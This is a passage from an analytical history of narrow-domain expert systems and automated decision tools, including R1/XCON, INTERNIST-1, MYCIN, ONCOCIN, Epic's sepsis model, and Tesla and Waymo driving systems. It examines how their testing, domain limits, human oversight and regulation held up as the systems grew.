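The computer came with a structured form that listed what to ask and examine, and some doctors also received regular feedback on their results. To separate these effects, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors at four of the hospitals into groups. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the forms alone and to 64.8% with forms and a computer, so more than half of the total improvement came with the forms alone. With forms, a computer and feedback, every hospital averaged at least 68%.

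A later randomised trial, the 1992 test in the earlier table, found less evidence that the program helped. Liu and colleagues describe how researchers randomly assigned 40 doctors, who saw 5,193 patients, to four levels of help. Doctors with no help admitted 43% of their patients to hospital. The rate was 38% with forms, 39% with forms and the program's output, and 34% with forms, output and monthly feedback meetings. Adding the program to the forms therefore produced no visible reduction in admissions. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many appendices burst.

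Random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of two periods, though admission rates measure good diagnosis only indirectly. In an earlier review, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), Sutton also attributed much of the benefit to structured data collection and some to feedback. Liu and colleagues estimated that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as the computer program.

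The benefits could also fade after a trial ended. In a longer series of 552 patients in Leeds, the share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, then rose back toward its old level after the trial closed in August 1972. A hospital that installs the software but leaves out the forms, training and feedback can't count on getting the same results, because the trial tested all four together.

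### Modern hospital software

Programs that learn from thousands of records have the same difficulty. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model into its software for the narrow task of warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

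In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported a test on about 38,000 hospital stays in which the model scored only 0.63. At an alert level within the range Epic recommended, it flagged 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. The researchers later found that the score depended heavily on when they measured it, and was 0.53 when they used only predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. Doctors usually already suspect an infection when they order one, so much of the model's apparent skill may have come from signs of their suspicions.

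Epic released a second version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Local training helps, but it may not restore the original performance. In Germany, researchers trained models for childhood appendicitis on 430 patients in Regensburg and tested them on 301 in Düsseldorf. Most of the measurements were distributed differently at the second hospital, and the models did worse. Retraining them on some of the Düsseldorf patients restored only part of the lost performance.

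### What a domain has to specify

De Dombal thought that a system of this kind should deal with a single clinical problem if possible. Hasman reports that his group's attempts to extend the program to gynaecological disorders and indigestion reduced its performance, which supports this view. But the program also did worse at other hospitals on the same clinical problem.

A usable description of a domain therefore has to include the population, the measurements and the users as well as the subject. The domain of the 1972 results was emergency surgical patients at one Leeds hospital, with pain of less than a week, whose findings a registrar had recorded using the group's definitions. "Acute abdominal pain" is too broad a description because it leaves most of this out. If any of those details changes, the old accuracy figure is a guess until someone tests the program again.

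A local test can be fairly small if it only needs to catch a large drop in performance. Suppose a hospital runs the program on 30 patients with appendicitis and rejects it if it misses three or more. A program that still finds 84 cases in 85 would fail this test less than 1% of the time, and one that finds only 72% would pass less than 1% of the time. The hospital would need about 107 patients to get 30 such cases if 28% of its patients have appendicitis, and about 500 if 6% do. It would also have to follow up the patients it sent home, since some missed cases would be among them.

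## How the domains grew: XCON and INTERNIST-1

A test result also goes out of date when the builders change the program, and they have many reasons to change a program that people find useful. R1, which configured computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was later renamed XCON, grew from about 250 rules in 1979 to about 6,200 in 1987. The builders of INTERNIST-1, by contrast, tried to cover all of internal medicine from the start, and later narrowed the program's role without reducing its knowledge.

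### How R1 completed an order

Digital let customers pick parts from a long list, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. John McDermott built R1 at Carnegie-Mellon University, and his paper *R1* (1980) describes many of the constraints the program applied. A small invented order shows how they interact.

Suppose a customer orders seven disk drives, one master tape drive and eight secondary tape drives that depend on the master. The order includes one massbus adaptor, which connects these drives to the computer, and two unibus adaptors, which connect other devices.

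1. A master tape drive can support only seven secondary ones, so R1 adds a part that turns one of the eight into a second master.
2. A massbus can take eight disk drives and master tape drives in total. There are now nine, so R1 adds a second massbus adaptor.
3. The order now has four adaptors of the two kinds. A computer with more than three needs an extra cabinet, so R1 adds that too.

The customer would have needed none of these additions if the order had included one fewer tape drive. R1 then had to place everything in cabinets, check the power supply and choose the cables. A typical order took about a thousand steps.

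Experts could easily describe the main stages of this work, but they had trouble listing the exceptions. When McDermott asked what he had missed, they usually assured him that he had everything. Then they looked at R1's output and asked how it could have done that. The first version, with about 250 rules, could configure simple orders correctly, and McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules. *The Formative Years*, McDermott's 1981 history of the project, points out that R1 needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

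### The acceptance test

In October and November 1979, Digital gave R1 the company's 50 most recently booked orders, and six experts checked the results. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes. Ten of these concerned finer details than Digital's human configurers normally worked out, and the experts thought R1 would probably do a better job than people, whose attention lapses. Digital decided to put R1 into regular use.

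If the 12 mistakes fell in 12 different orders, R1 got 38 of the 50 right, or 76%. McDermott had promised at least 75%. But the experts received the orders in groups of ten, and after each group the developers corrected R1 and reran the orders it had got wrong, so no single version processed all 50. The final version configured the rerun orders properly, which shows that the repairs worked on those orders but is little evidence of how R1 would do on new ones.

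Fifty orders also left many of the rules nearly untested. In a sample of 20 orders, McDermott found that an order used about 44% of the rules on average, and that none of the 20 used about a third of the rules. He expected 200 orders to leave very few unused. A rule that matters in one order out of a hundred has about a 61% chance of never coming up in a test of 50 (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61).

### Accuracy in use

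By April 1980, R1 had configured more than 300 further orders, and experts had found only nine of the results unacceptable, about 3%. Then, from May to December, staff at the assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders R1 processed.

The reports fell about evenly into five classes: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, data entry errors, and mistaken complaints. If each of these orders had one problem, each class accounts for about 8% of all orders, and the first three, which were faults in R1's own knowledge, account for about 24%. Many people at Digital were disturbed because they had expected R1 to get at least 90% of orders right soon after the acceptance test.

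McDermott explains that R1 was still inexperienced and had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. That is surely part of the reason, but several other things changed in the same year. R1 spread to all of Digital's assembly plants in the United States. The average order became considerably more complex. The new report form probably captured problems that nobody would have written down before. And McDermott's group had rewritten the program in a newer language, cutting it from 750 rules to about 500.

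McDermott's history mentions no second acceptance test for the rewritten program. The 3% error rate was for one version of R1 on orders from early 1980, and by the summer Digital was using a different version on harder orders. Nobody can now tell how much of the rise came from the program, the orders or the form.

The errors did limited damage because Digital had restricted R1's authority. At the first plant, the person who used to configure these computers became R1's supervisor and checked its diagrams before technicians built anything from them. The other plants also had R1 supervisors, who submitted the problem reports.

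### What the new rules were for

The table shows R1's growth over its first five years. The figures for 1982 and 1983 come from Bachant and McDermott's *R1 Revisited* (1984), as reported in KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history.

| Date | Rules | Computers R1 could configure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 1979 | about 250 | VAX-11/780, simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | VAX-11/780 |
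| June 1980 | about 500 (after the rewrite) | VAX-11/780 |
| December 1980 | about 850 | VAX-11/780 and 750 |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | Also the VAX-11/730 and PDP-11/23+ |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | Every Digital system sold in significant volume |

The reasons for growth are clearest in the second half of 1980, when R1 gained about 350 rules. About 100 added knowledge that the problem reports had shown was missing, and the other 250 gave R1 new abilities.

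About 50 of those came from a complaint in July 1980. A plant manager said that R1 was less helpful than it might be because it added missing parts to incomplete orders, which made up about a fifth of the total. This shocked the developers, since adding missing parts was one of the main reasons for building R1. But when a plant received an incomplete order, it assembled what it could from the parts listed and asked the customer about the rest. The developers changed R1 to configure such orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without. The acceptance test hadn't revealed this problem because the experts were judging whether R1's configurations were correct, which they were, and not whether they were what the plant needed.

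The same plant then asked for R1 to handle customers who bought many nearly identical computers and wanted them arranged in a particular way. This took about 100 rules. Another 100 rules let R1 plan where the cabinets would stand in the customer's room. Digital wanted this because it planned to move R1 into sales offices, where staff would know what the room looked like.

Bobrow and colleagues give a breakdown of about 2,500 rules that Digital added as R1 developed into XCON. Their percentages correspond to roughly these numbers:

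| Purpose | Share | Rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major refinements of existing knowledge | just under 40% | just under 1,000 |
| Minor refinements to improve the output | 10% | 250 |
| New types of computer | about 35% | 875 |
| A wider task, such as floor layout | about 15% | 375 |

About half of the new rules therefore went into doing the existing job better. Even if Digital had frozen XCON's domain, the program would have kept changing for years.

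The last row is growth that Digital chose because the program was useful. New types of computer are harder to classify. When Digital launched another VAX, someone had to add it to XCON or configure those orders by hand, so the product line more or less forced that growth. But Digital was already selling the PDP-11 family when the project began, and it chose to extend XCON to those computers because the program was successful.

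McDermott's group had nearly started with the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many components as the VAX and looser rules for combining them. He thought that if they had, Digital would probably never have adopted R1. The narrower first task let the program show steady progress while few people believed in it, and that progress won the support that later made the expansion possible. The narrow domain helped R1 get started, but nobody involved seems to have regarded it as a limit to preserve.

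### The cost of upkeep

McDermott and his collaborators spent less than a person-year building the version that passed the acceptance test. By the end of 1980, Digital had a group of 12 to maintain and extend it: a manager, three people collecting data about components, five working on the rules, and three helping the rest of the company use the program. The rule writers needed about three months to become proficient in the language. Bobrow and colleagues put the total effort by 1986 at more than 50 person-years, and say that maintenance was still expensive but well worth it.

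Adding rules to XCON was easy in the early years. McDermott reported that even large, unplanned extensions needed virtually no changes to the existing rules. But *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had reached 6,200 rules, that about half of them changed every year, and that the program was becoming increasingly hard to change. Digital was rewriting it again, in a language designed to make maintenance easier.

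Half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed each year, or about 60 a week. The experts in the 1979 test spent about 58 hours checking 50 orders, which is more than a working week. If Digital had repeated that test on the 1987 version of XCON, about 60 rules would have changed before the experts finished, unless the company had stopped all other work on the program.

Even if only 60 of 6,200 rules changed in a week, most orders could depend on at least one of them, because each order uses many rules. Suppose an order uses only 5% of the rules, far below the 44% in McDermott's early sample, and the 60 changes are scattered at random. The chance that the order uses none of the changed rules is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so after one week about 95% of orders would depend on at least one rule that had changed since the test. The true share was probably lower because real changes cluster around new products,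 and most changes are harmless to most orders. Still, an accuracy figure for XCON could stay current for only a short time. Digital could rerun a library of old orders after each change, but it would learn about new kinds of order mainly from the problem reports.

McDermott saw this early, and called the reports a way of continuously testing R1. He thought of R1 as an expert, and wrote that when experts are finished, "they're dead." Its supporters at Digital thought of it as a program, which can be finished, and he worried they didn't realise it would always make mistakes.

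### Programs that fed each other

Digital and Carnegie-Mellon also built programs for related jobs. XSEL helped a salesperson list the main components a customer needed, such as a processor, memory and printers. It passed the list, with any special constraints for that customer, to R1, which added the cabinets, cables and controllers and configured the whole system. McDermott's group planned a third program, ISA, to schedule orders, so that XSEL could consider the delivery date when choosing components. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989) describes how this work grew over a decade into a core group of configuration systems.

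Each of these programs had a fairly narrow task, but together they were meant to cover most of the process from a sales conversation to a delivery date. Testing each program separately wouldn't be enough to validate the combination. If XSEL picked a processor that was too small for a customer's needs, R1 could configure the order correctly and the customer would still get the wrong computer. In the 1979 test, the experts checked R1's work on orders that people had written, and they had no reason to ask whether the customer had ordered the right thing.

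### INTERNIST-1

The internist Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople began INTERNIST-1 at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s. Internal medicine covers most non-surgical disease in adults, and by 1982 the program had profiles of about 500 diseases. Each profile listed the findings that occur with the disease. Each finding had one number for how strongly it suggests the disease and another for how often patients with the disease have it.

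INTERNIST-1 scores each disease that could explain some of the patient's findings. A disease gains points for findings it explains and loses points for expected findings that are absent and for important findings it leaves unexplained. The program then compares the leading disease with its closest rivals, asks questions to distinguish them, and makes a diagnosis when one disease is far enough ahead. Since a patient may have several diseases, it sets aside the findings explained by the first diagnosis and repeats the process with the rest.

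*INTERNIST-I, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test of the program on 19 difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic exercises. In these exercises, an invited expert discusses the case from the written record before a pathologist reveals the answer. The patients had 43 confirmed diagnoses in total.

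| Who made the diagnoses | Correct, out of 43 |
| --- | --- |
| INTERNIST-1 | 25 (58%) |
| The hospital's own clinicians | 28 (65%) |
| The invited experts | 35 (81%) |

The correct diagnoses came from pathology, which is a firmer standard than the panels of specialists who judged MYCIN. The program and the clinicians differed by three diagnoses, which is too few to mean much, especially with only 19 patients. The program and the invited experts differed by ten, which is harder to attribute to chance. This second comparison is also fairer, because the program and the experts both worked from a written account of the case.

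Miller, Pople and Myers concluded that INTERNIST-1 wasn't reliable enough for clinical use. It couldn't reason about anatomy or the order in which symptoms had appeared, and it couldn't consider several problem areas together when listing possible diagnoses. It also sometimes attributed findings to the wrong cause, and it couldn't explain its reasoning.

Adding more diseases would not have corrected these faults, and could have made at least one worse. Suppose a patient has two diseases that can both cause fever, and the second is causing it. If the program diagnoses the first disease, it treats the fever as explained and no longer counts it as evidence for the second. Each added disease that can cause fever gives the program more chances to make this mistake. INTERNIST-1 was much broader than MYCIN, but its builders had broadened it by adding profiles of the same kind, which had no place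 for facts about time or anatomy.

In the 1980s, Miller, Myers and their colleagues reworked the program into QMR (Quick Medical Reference). *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (Miller and Masarie, 1990) explains the thinking behind it. The older approach assumed that a doctor who couldn't diagnose a patient would give the program all the facts and wait for the answer. Miller and Masarie objected that this made the doctor a passive observer, even though the doctor knew the patient far better than any program could.

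QMR kept the broad knowledge of INTERNIST-1 but let the doctor decide how to use it. The doctor can look up the typical findings of a disease, or ask which diseases could cause an unusual combination of findings. The doctor can still ask for a ranked list of diagnoses, the function that Berner and colleagues tested in 1994.

This restricted the program's authority and was a sensible response to the test results, since a doctor can notice that a symptom came too early to fit a suggested disease. To find out whether it made patients safer, researchers would have had to compare the decisions of doctors using QMR with those of doctors using INTERNIST-1 or no program. Berner and colleagues scored the programs' lists of diagnoses, so their results don't show whether it did.

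### MYCIN's extension to meningitis

The MYCIN team extended their program more carefully than Digital extended R1. When they added meningitis, they ran a separate evaluation instead of relying on the results for blood infections.

Even so, they tested only the part they had added. None of the three formal studies tested the program on blood infections again after the meningitis rules were in place, so the 1976 results applied to an older version. The rules for both kinds of infection used the same inference engine and list of organisms, so new rules could in principle have changed the advice on blood infections, though rerunning old cases would have caught some of those changes.

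The team was also free to be careful because nobody depended on the program. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the team retired the infectious disease knowledge base in 1978, before any trial on the wards. No hospital or manager was pressing them to extend MYCIN to pneumonia or new antibiotics, whereas R1's developers faced such demands within months of deployment. MYCIN shows that a team can retest after an extension, but not that a team would keep doing so under such pressure.

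### Whether growth made the programs less safe

To show that an extension had made a program less safe, evaluators would need to run the old and new versions on the same fresh cases from both the original domain and the new one. They would also need to sort the errors by potential harm, since a single accuracy figure can be misleading.

Suppose 10 of every 100 patients at a hospital have a disease missing from a program's list. The program diagnoses 80 of the other 90 correctly and gets all 10 wrong. After its builders add the disease, it correctly diagnoses 76 of the 90 and 7 of the 10.

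| | Original diseases (90 patients) | Added disease (10 patients) | All 100 patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 80 correct (89%) | 0 correct | 80 correct |
| After | 76 correct (84%) | 7 correct | 83 correct |

The program is now worse at diagnosing the original diseases, because it sometimes attributes their symptoms to the new one, but it diagnoses three more patients correctly overall. If the four new errors are missed cases of appendicitis and the seven new successes are cases of indigestion, the extension has probably done more harm than good.

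The closest thing to such evidence is the Leeds program for abdominal pain, which performed worse after its builders extended it. But a lower score on a wider task doesn't rule out an improvement like the one in the table.

R1's problem reports give a rough upper limit on how many orders its extensions spoiled. If an extension had broken a rule that used to work, the fault should mostly have appeared under "wrong rules", which affected about 8% of orders in 1980. Some of those rules had presumably been wrong from the start, so extensions probably spoiled fewer than 8% of orders. The extensions also let R1 handle many orders it couldn't have configured before. Digital could have learned more by comparing reports on ordinary VAX-11/780 orders before and after each extension, but McDermott gives only the totals.

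R1's mistakes also did little harm. A bad configuration usually meant a delay while the plant waited for a part, and the customer didn't pay until the computer worked. Digital could therefore use R1 on real orders and fix its mistakes as they appeared. A hospital that extended a diagnostic program in the same way would expose patients to the program's mistakes.

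## Keeping systems to their approved use

If builders can extend a program at will, its limits depend partly on the user who decides whether to follow its advice, the company that sells it, and the regulator that permits the sale. In medicine, they depended mainly on the user. Companies that automate driving have tried several other arrangements, and crash investigations provide a much better record of how those worked.

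### The doctor as the safeguard

MYCIN's builders left every prescription to a doctor. This protects a patient from bad advice only if the doctor notices a problem, has time to think about it, and knows a better treatment or whom to ask for one. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that MYCIN's style of consultation "assumes a cooperative and knowledgeable user".

The same group changed the doctor's role in ONCOCIN, the chemotherapy program whose rules Suwa and colleagues had checked. Doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic began using it on a small scale in May 1981. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the MYCIN team's book, describes a typical visit. After examining the patient, the doctor filled in an on-screen copy of the clinic's usual paper form, which took five to seven minutes. The program then proposed a treatment, which the doctor accepted or changed.

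At first, ONCOCIN required doctors to justify even tiny changes, such as adjusting a dose to suit a convenient pill size. Doctors complained, so the team's cancer specialists set a range for each drug, and the program accepted changes within that range without requiring a reason. Requiring reasons may stop doctors from carelessly overriding good advice, but it also creates a safety risk, because a busy doctor can avoid giving a reason by accepting bad advice.

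The team then experimented with a version that criticised the doctor's own plan. The doctor entered a treatment first, and the program commented only if it rated that treatment significantly worse than its own. The doctor therefore had to choose a treatment before seeing the program's, and the program did not interrupt when the plan was sensible.

This arrangement is good at catching a doctor's slips, but it doesn't catch problems that both the doctor and the program miss. Suppose a doctor plans a dose of 100 mg, and the program calculates 95 mg and accepts anything from 85 to 105 mg, so it gives no warning. If the patient also takes another medicine that makes any dose above 50 mg dangerous, and the program has no information about that medicine, it still gives no warning, and the doctor might reasonably mistake the lack of one for approval.

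Miller and Masarie argued against the "Greek Oracle" style of consultation, which they thought had contributed to doctors' lack of interest in diagnostic programs. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, adds that one INTERNIST-1 case typically took 60 to 90 minutes of a doctor's time, and that most doctors keep some diagnostic ability when a case is hard. INTERNIST-1's successor, QMR, could criticise a doctor's proposed diagnosis by listing the findings the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that were absent, and the questions worth asking next.

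In the 2002 lecture *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, Miller called the user the system's "pilot" and argued that researchers should evaluate the person and the program together. None of MYCIN's three formal tests evaluated the two together.

### How little anyone used these programs

Nobody used MYCIN routinely to treat patients. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives several reasons. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on, and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could have taken 30 minutes to an hour. Most doctors were also satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, regardless of what reviews of their prescribing showed. Two of the project's physicians were leaving Stanford, and the computer scientists wanted to start on a better design.

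The narrow domain was also part of the problem. *Major Lessons from This Work* explains that MYCIN would not have been cost-effective for problems as narrow as meningitis and bacteremia, given the price of the computers and the gaps in the program's knowledge. The builders had limited the domain so they could finish the program, but this left it covering too little to be worth a doctor's effort. A company in that position would have had a strong reason to add more diseases.

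MYCIN's record of causing no harm on unsuitable cases is nearly worthless as evidence about domain restriction, because doctors never relied on it for any cases. The rule that *n* cases without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/*n* gives no limit when *n* is zero. The knowledge base also went out of date within five years, as new antibiotics changed the treatment of common infections. If hospitals had been using MYCIN, somebody would have had to update it or make them stop.

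Other programs were hardly used more. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported that few if any programs were in active use as consultants to physicians. Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, agreed that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use but called this misleading, because many simpler systems were everywhere. In a 2002 lecture, he identified the kinds that had spread as small programs that interpret electrocardiograms, blood gases and lung tests.

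The equipment helps keep those programs within their domain. A program that reads heart tracings gets its data from a heart monitor, so nobody is likely to use it to diagnose a rash. ONCOCIN was similarly limited because it handled only patients enrolled in particular research plans for treating cancer, and the clinic knew who they were before they arrived. A member of the project was also on hand whenever the system was running. By contrast, whether a patient fell within MYCIN's domain depended on what was wrong with them, which the doctor often didn't know.

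### How people respond to wrong advice

*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* summarises two later experiments on how well doctors reject bad advice. Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice made physicians less accurate whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a radiologist. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists AI suggestions for classifying mammograms, some of them deliberately wrong, and found that the wrong ones misled even the most experienced radiologists to some extent.

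The 2023 mammogram experiment had 27 radiologists and gives a sense of the size of the effect.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI's suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but the very experienced readers still got most of these cases wrong. They also rejected or changed about 18% of correct suggestions, so expert review can lower overall accuracy. If a program is right 90% of the time, a very experienced reader with these rates would be right in 0.9 × 82.3% + 0.1 × 45.5% = 78.6% of cases. The reader and the program are equally accurate when the program's accuracy *a* satisfies 0.823*a* + 0.455(1 − *a*) = *a*, which gives *a* = 72%. Review by such a reader improves on a less accurate program but lowers accuracy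 once the program is right more than 72% of the time.

The 72% is only illustrative, because real readers would probably trust an accurate program more than assumed here. It also counts all errors equally, though a reviewer who catches a rare fatal mistake and introduces several trivial ones may still be worth having.

Doctors wanted explanations from programs like MYCIN, but explanations may not be much of a safeguard. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* reports an experiment on deciding how urgently patients need care. It measured doctors' reliance on the system by the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate toward the advice they receive. Someone who starts at 40, receives a suggestion of 60 and settles on 50 has given it a weight of 0.5. Some physicians read the explanations and questioned details in them,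 but on average explaining the advice did not change its weight.

Asking for the doctor's judgement first, as the critiquing version of ONCOCIN did, looks more promising. Many physicians interviewed for *Nothing works without the doctor* preferred to assess the case completely and then use the system to question their assessment. The radiology paper also suggests, as a hypothesis to test, recording the doctor's and the model's opinions separately before either can influence the other.

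Doctors' sense of control is a poor guide to how much control they have. *Many roads lead to Rome* found that nearly all the physicians interviewed wanted a human to keep final responsibility, but that feeling in charge mattered more to them than being in charge. A hospital could therefore satisfy its staff with an override button that they almost never press.

### How medical regulators used the idea

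In 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drafted a software policy that exempted programs from active regulation if a competent person could intervene before the output affected a patient's health. MYCIN would have been a natural candidate for the exemption. The agency revised the draft in 1989 but never made it final. According to the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019), medical software then became more common, varied and complex. The agency withdrew the draft in 2005.

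Congress wrote a similar exemption into law in 2016. Software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One condition excludes software that analyses medical images. The fourth, quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), requires that professionals be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they aren't meant to "rely primarily on" the software.

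This condition concerns the software's purpose and design. A maker can meet it by displaying the reasons for each recommendation, even if most doctors then accept the recommendation without reading them. The triage experiment suggests that displaying reasons may not change much.

The current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on January 29 to replace the January 6 version. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that the agency made the January 6 changes without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as help for AI, although the document doesn't specifically mention AI.

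According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the FDA's 2022 guidance required software to give more than one recommendation, but the agency now intends not to enforce its device rules against software that gives only one, provided that only one is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter note that the FDA doesn't define the phrase. In MYCIN's meningitis study, eight specialists split evenly on whether penicillin alone was acceptable for one patient. A developer who consulted only the four who accepted it could have concluded in good faith that there was only one appropriate option. A doctor who sees only that option can simply agree with it, without having to choose from a list.

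Generative AI is making these boundaries harder to draw. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use it and asked for comments on how to assess their risks before and after sale. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the proposed framework as having one axis for how independently a device acts and another for how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Neither axis measures how narrow the device's domain is. MYCIN would score low for independence and high for consequences, and adding another hundred diseases to it wouldn't necessarily change either score.

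*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) describes provider groups' argument that developers should answer for the tools' safety and performance because they are best placed to evaluate them. This argument is compatible with doctors making the final decision about each patient, but it implies that their decision is no substitute for testing the device. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* also reports doubts about the FDA's legal authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

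### The European exemption for narrow tasks

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies lighter rules to some AI systems because their tasks are narrow. It classes AI used in certain areas, such as hiring, education and access to credit, as high-risk, and requires developers of these systems to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. But Article 6(3) exempts a system in these areas if it poses no significant risk of harm, and one way to qualify is to perform only a "narrow procedural task". The Act's examples include sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicate applications.

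A tool that sorts job applications by the post applied for probably qualifies for the exemption. If the company selling it then adds a score for how well each applicant suits the post, the tool evaluates people and could easily keep someone from getting a job. The subject is still job applications, and the added feature might take an afternoon to write. But the exemption depends on the task, so it should be reassessed whenever the task changes. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies.

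The developer decides whether a system qualifies, records the reasons, and registers the system in a public database. An authority can challenge the decision later. A customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's legal duties. This at least gives someone a reason to notice the change.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date for these high-risk rules to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the areas above. It also proposed dropping the registration requirement for exempt systems, which would make it harder for authorities to learn which developers had declared their own systems narrow.

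### Limits on where a car drives itself

Driving offers a better test than medicine because millions of people use automated driving systems and crashes leave evidence. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as type of road, place, speed, weather and time of day. The term comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which also sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must watch the road constantly. At Level 4 the car needs no human driver within its domain and must bring itself to a safe stop if it can't continue.

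Some carmakers design their systems to work only in the approved domain. General Motors' Super Cruise, a Level 2 system, works only on roads that the company has mapped, and uses a camera to check that the driver is looking ahead. According to Tesla's owner's manual, the steering feature of Autopilot, also Level 2, was meant for controlled-access highways, which have no cross traffic, but drivers could turn it on elsewhere.

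In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and killed the Tesla's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that he had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's overreliance on automation, and found that Autopilot's design had permitted that overreliance. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and find better ways to sense whether the driver is paying attention.

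In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver died too. He had turned on Autopilot about ten seconds before the crash. Tesla told the NTSB that limits on the operational design domain didn't apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. This is the same argument as the one for leaving the decision to the doctor, but a driver may have only a second or two to intervene.

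The NTSB can only make recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can require a recall, but it had closed its own investigation of the Williston crash in January 2017 without finding a defect. It opened another in 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The recall's software update added more prominent warnings and extra checks on the driver, but it did not confine the steering feature to controlled-access highways.

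NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. The agency immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, since updated cars were still crashing and owners could switch off part of the remedy. The figures show that many drivers were not supervising Autopilot as its design required, though they don't show that it crashed more often than human drivers would have in the same conditions.

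Like Tesla, other carmakers left a lot to the driver. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, rated 14 partial automation systems on how well they guarded against misuse and inattention. It rated 11 poor, two marginal (including Super Cruise) and one acceptable.

### Driverless taxis

During a 2013 trial, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, filmed employees using their phones and even sleeping while testing its cars, though they had promised to watch the road. The project then gave up on systems that needed a human to take over and worked on cars that needed no driver.

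Waymo's taxis enforce much of their domain themselves. The software rejects trips outside the service area, and the company can suspend service in bad weather. A study by Waymo's researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It estimated 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar streets in the same cities. This is far more evidence than any expert system had, but it applies only to the streets studied. It doesn't cover freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in November 2025.

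Keeping a taxi inside its domain doesn't guarantee that it will drive safely there. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 cases of Waymo taxis illegally passing stopped school buses, some of them after a software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles in December. School buses are common on city streets, so these failures happened inside the domain, and a map boundary couldn't have prevented them.

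Later that month, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation. The company reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and stationary taxis blocked streets until Waymo suspended the service.

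Asking for help is a form of abstention, and it can fail when many cases become unusual at once. Suppose 1,000 driverless taxis each request help once every ten hours, and each request takes two minutes to handle. That makes 100 requests an hour, or 200 minutes of work, which four people can handle. If a power cut makes each taxi request help every ten minutes, there are 6,000 requests an hour and the company needs 200 people. A hospital whose diagnostic program refers unfamiliar cases to a specialist could have the same problem at the start of an epidemic.

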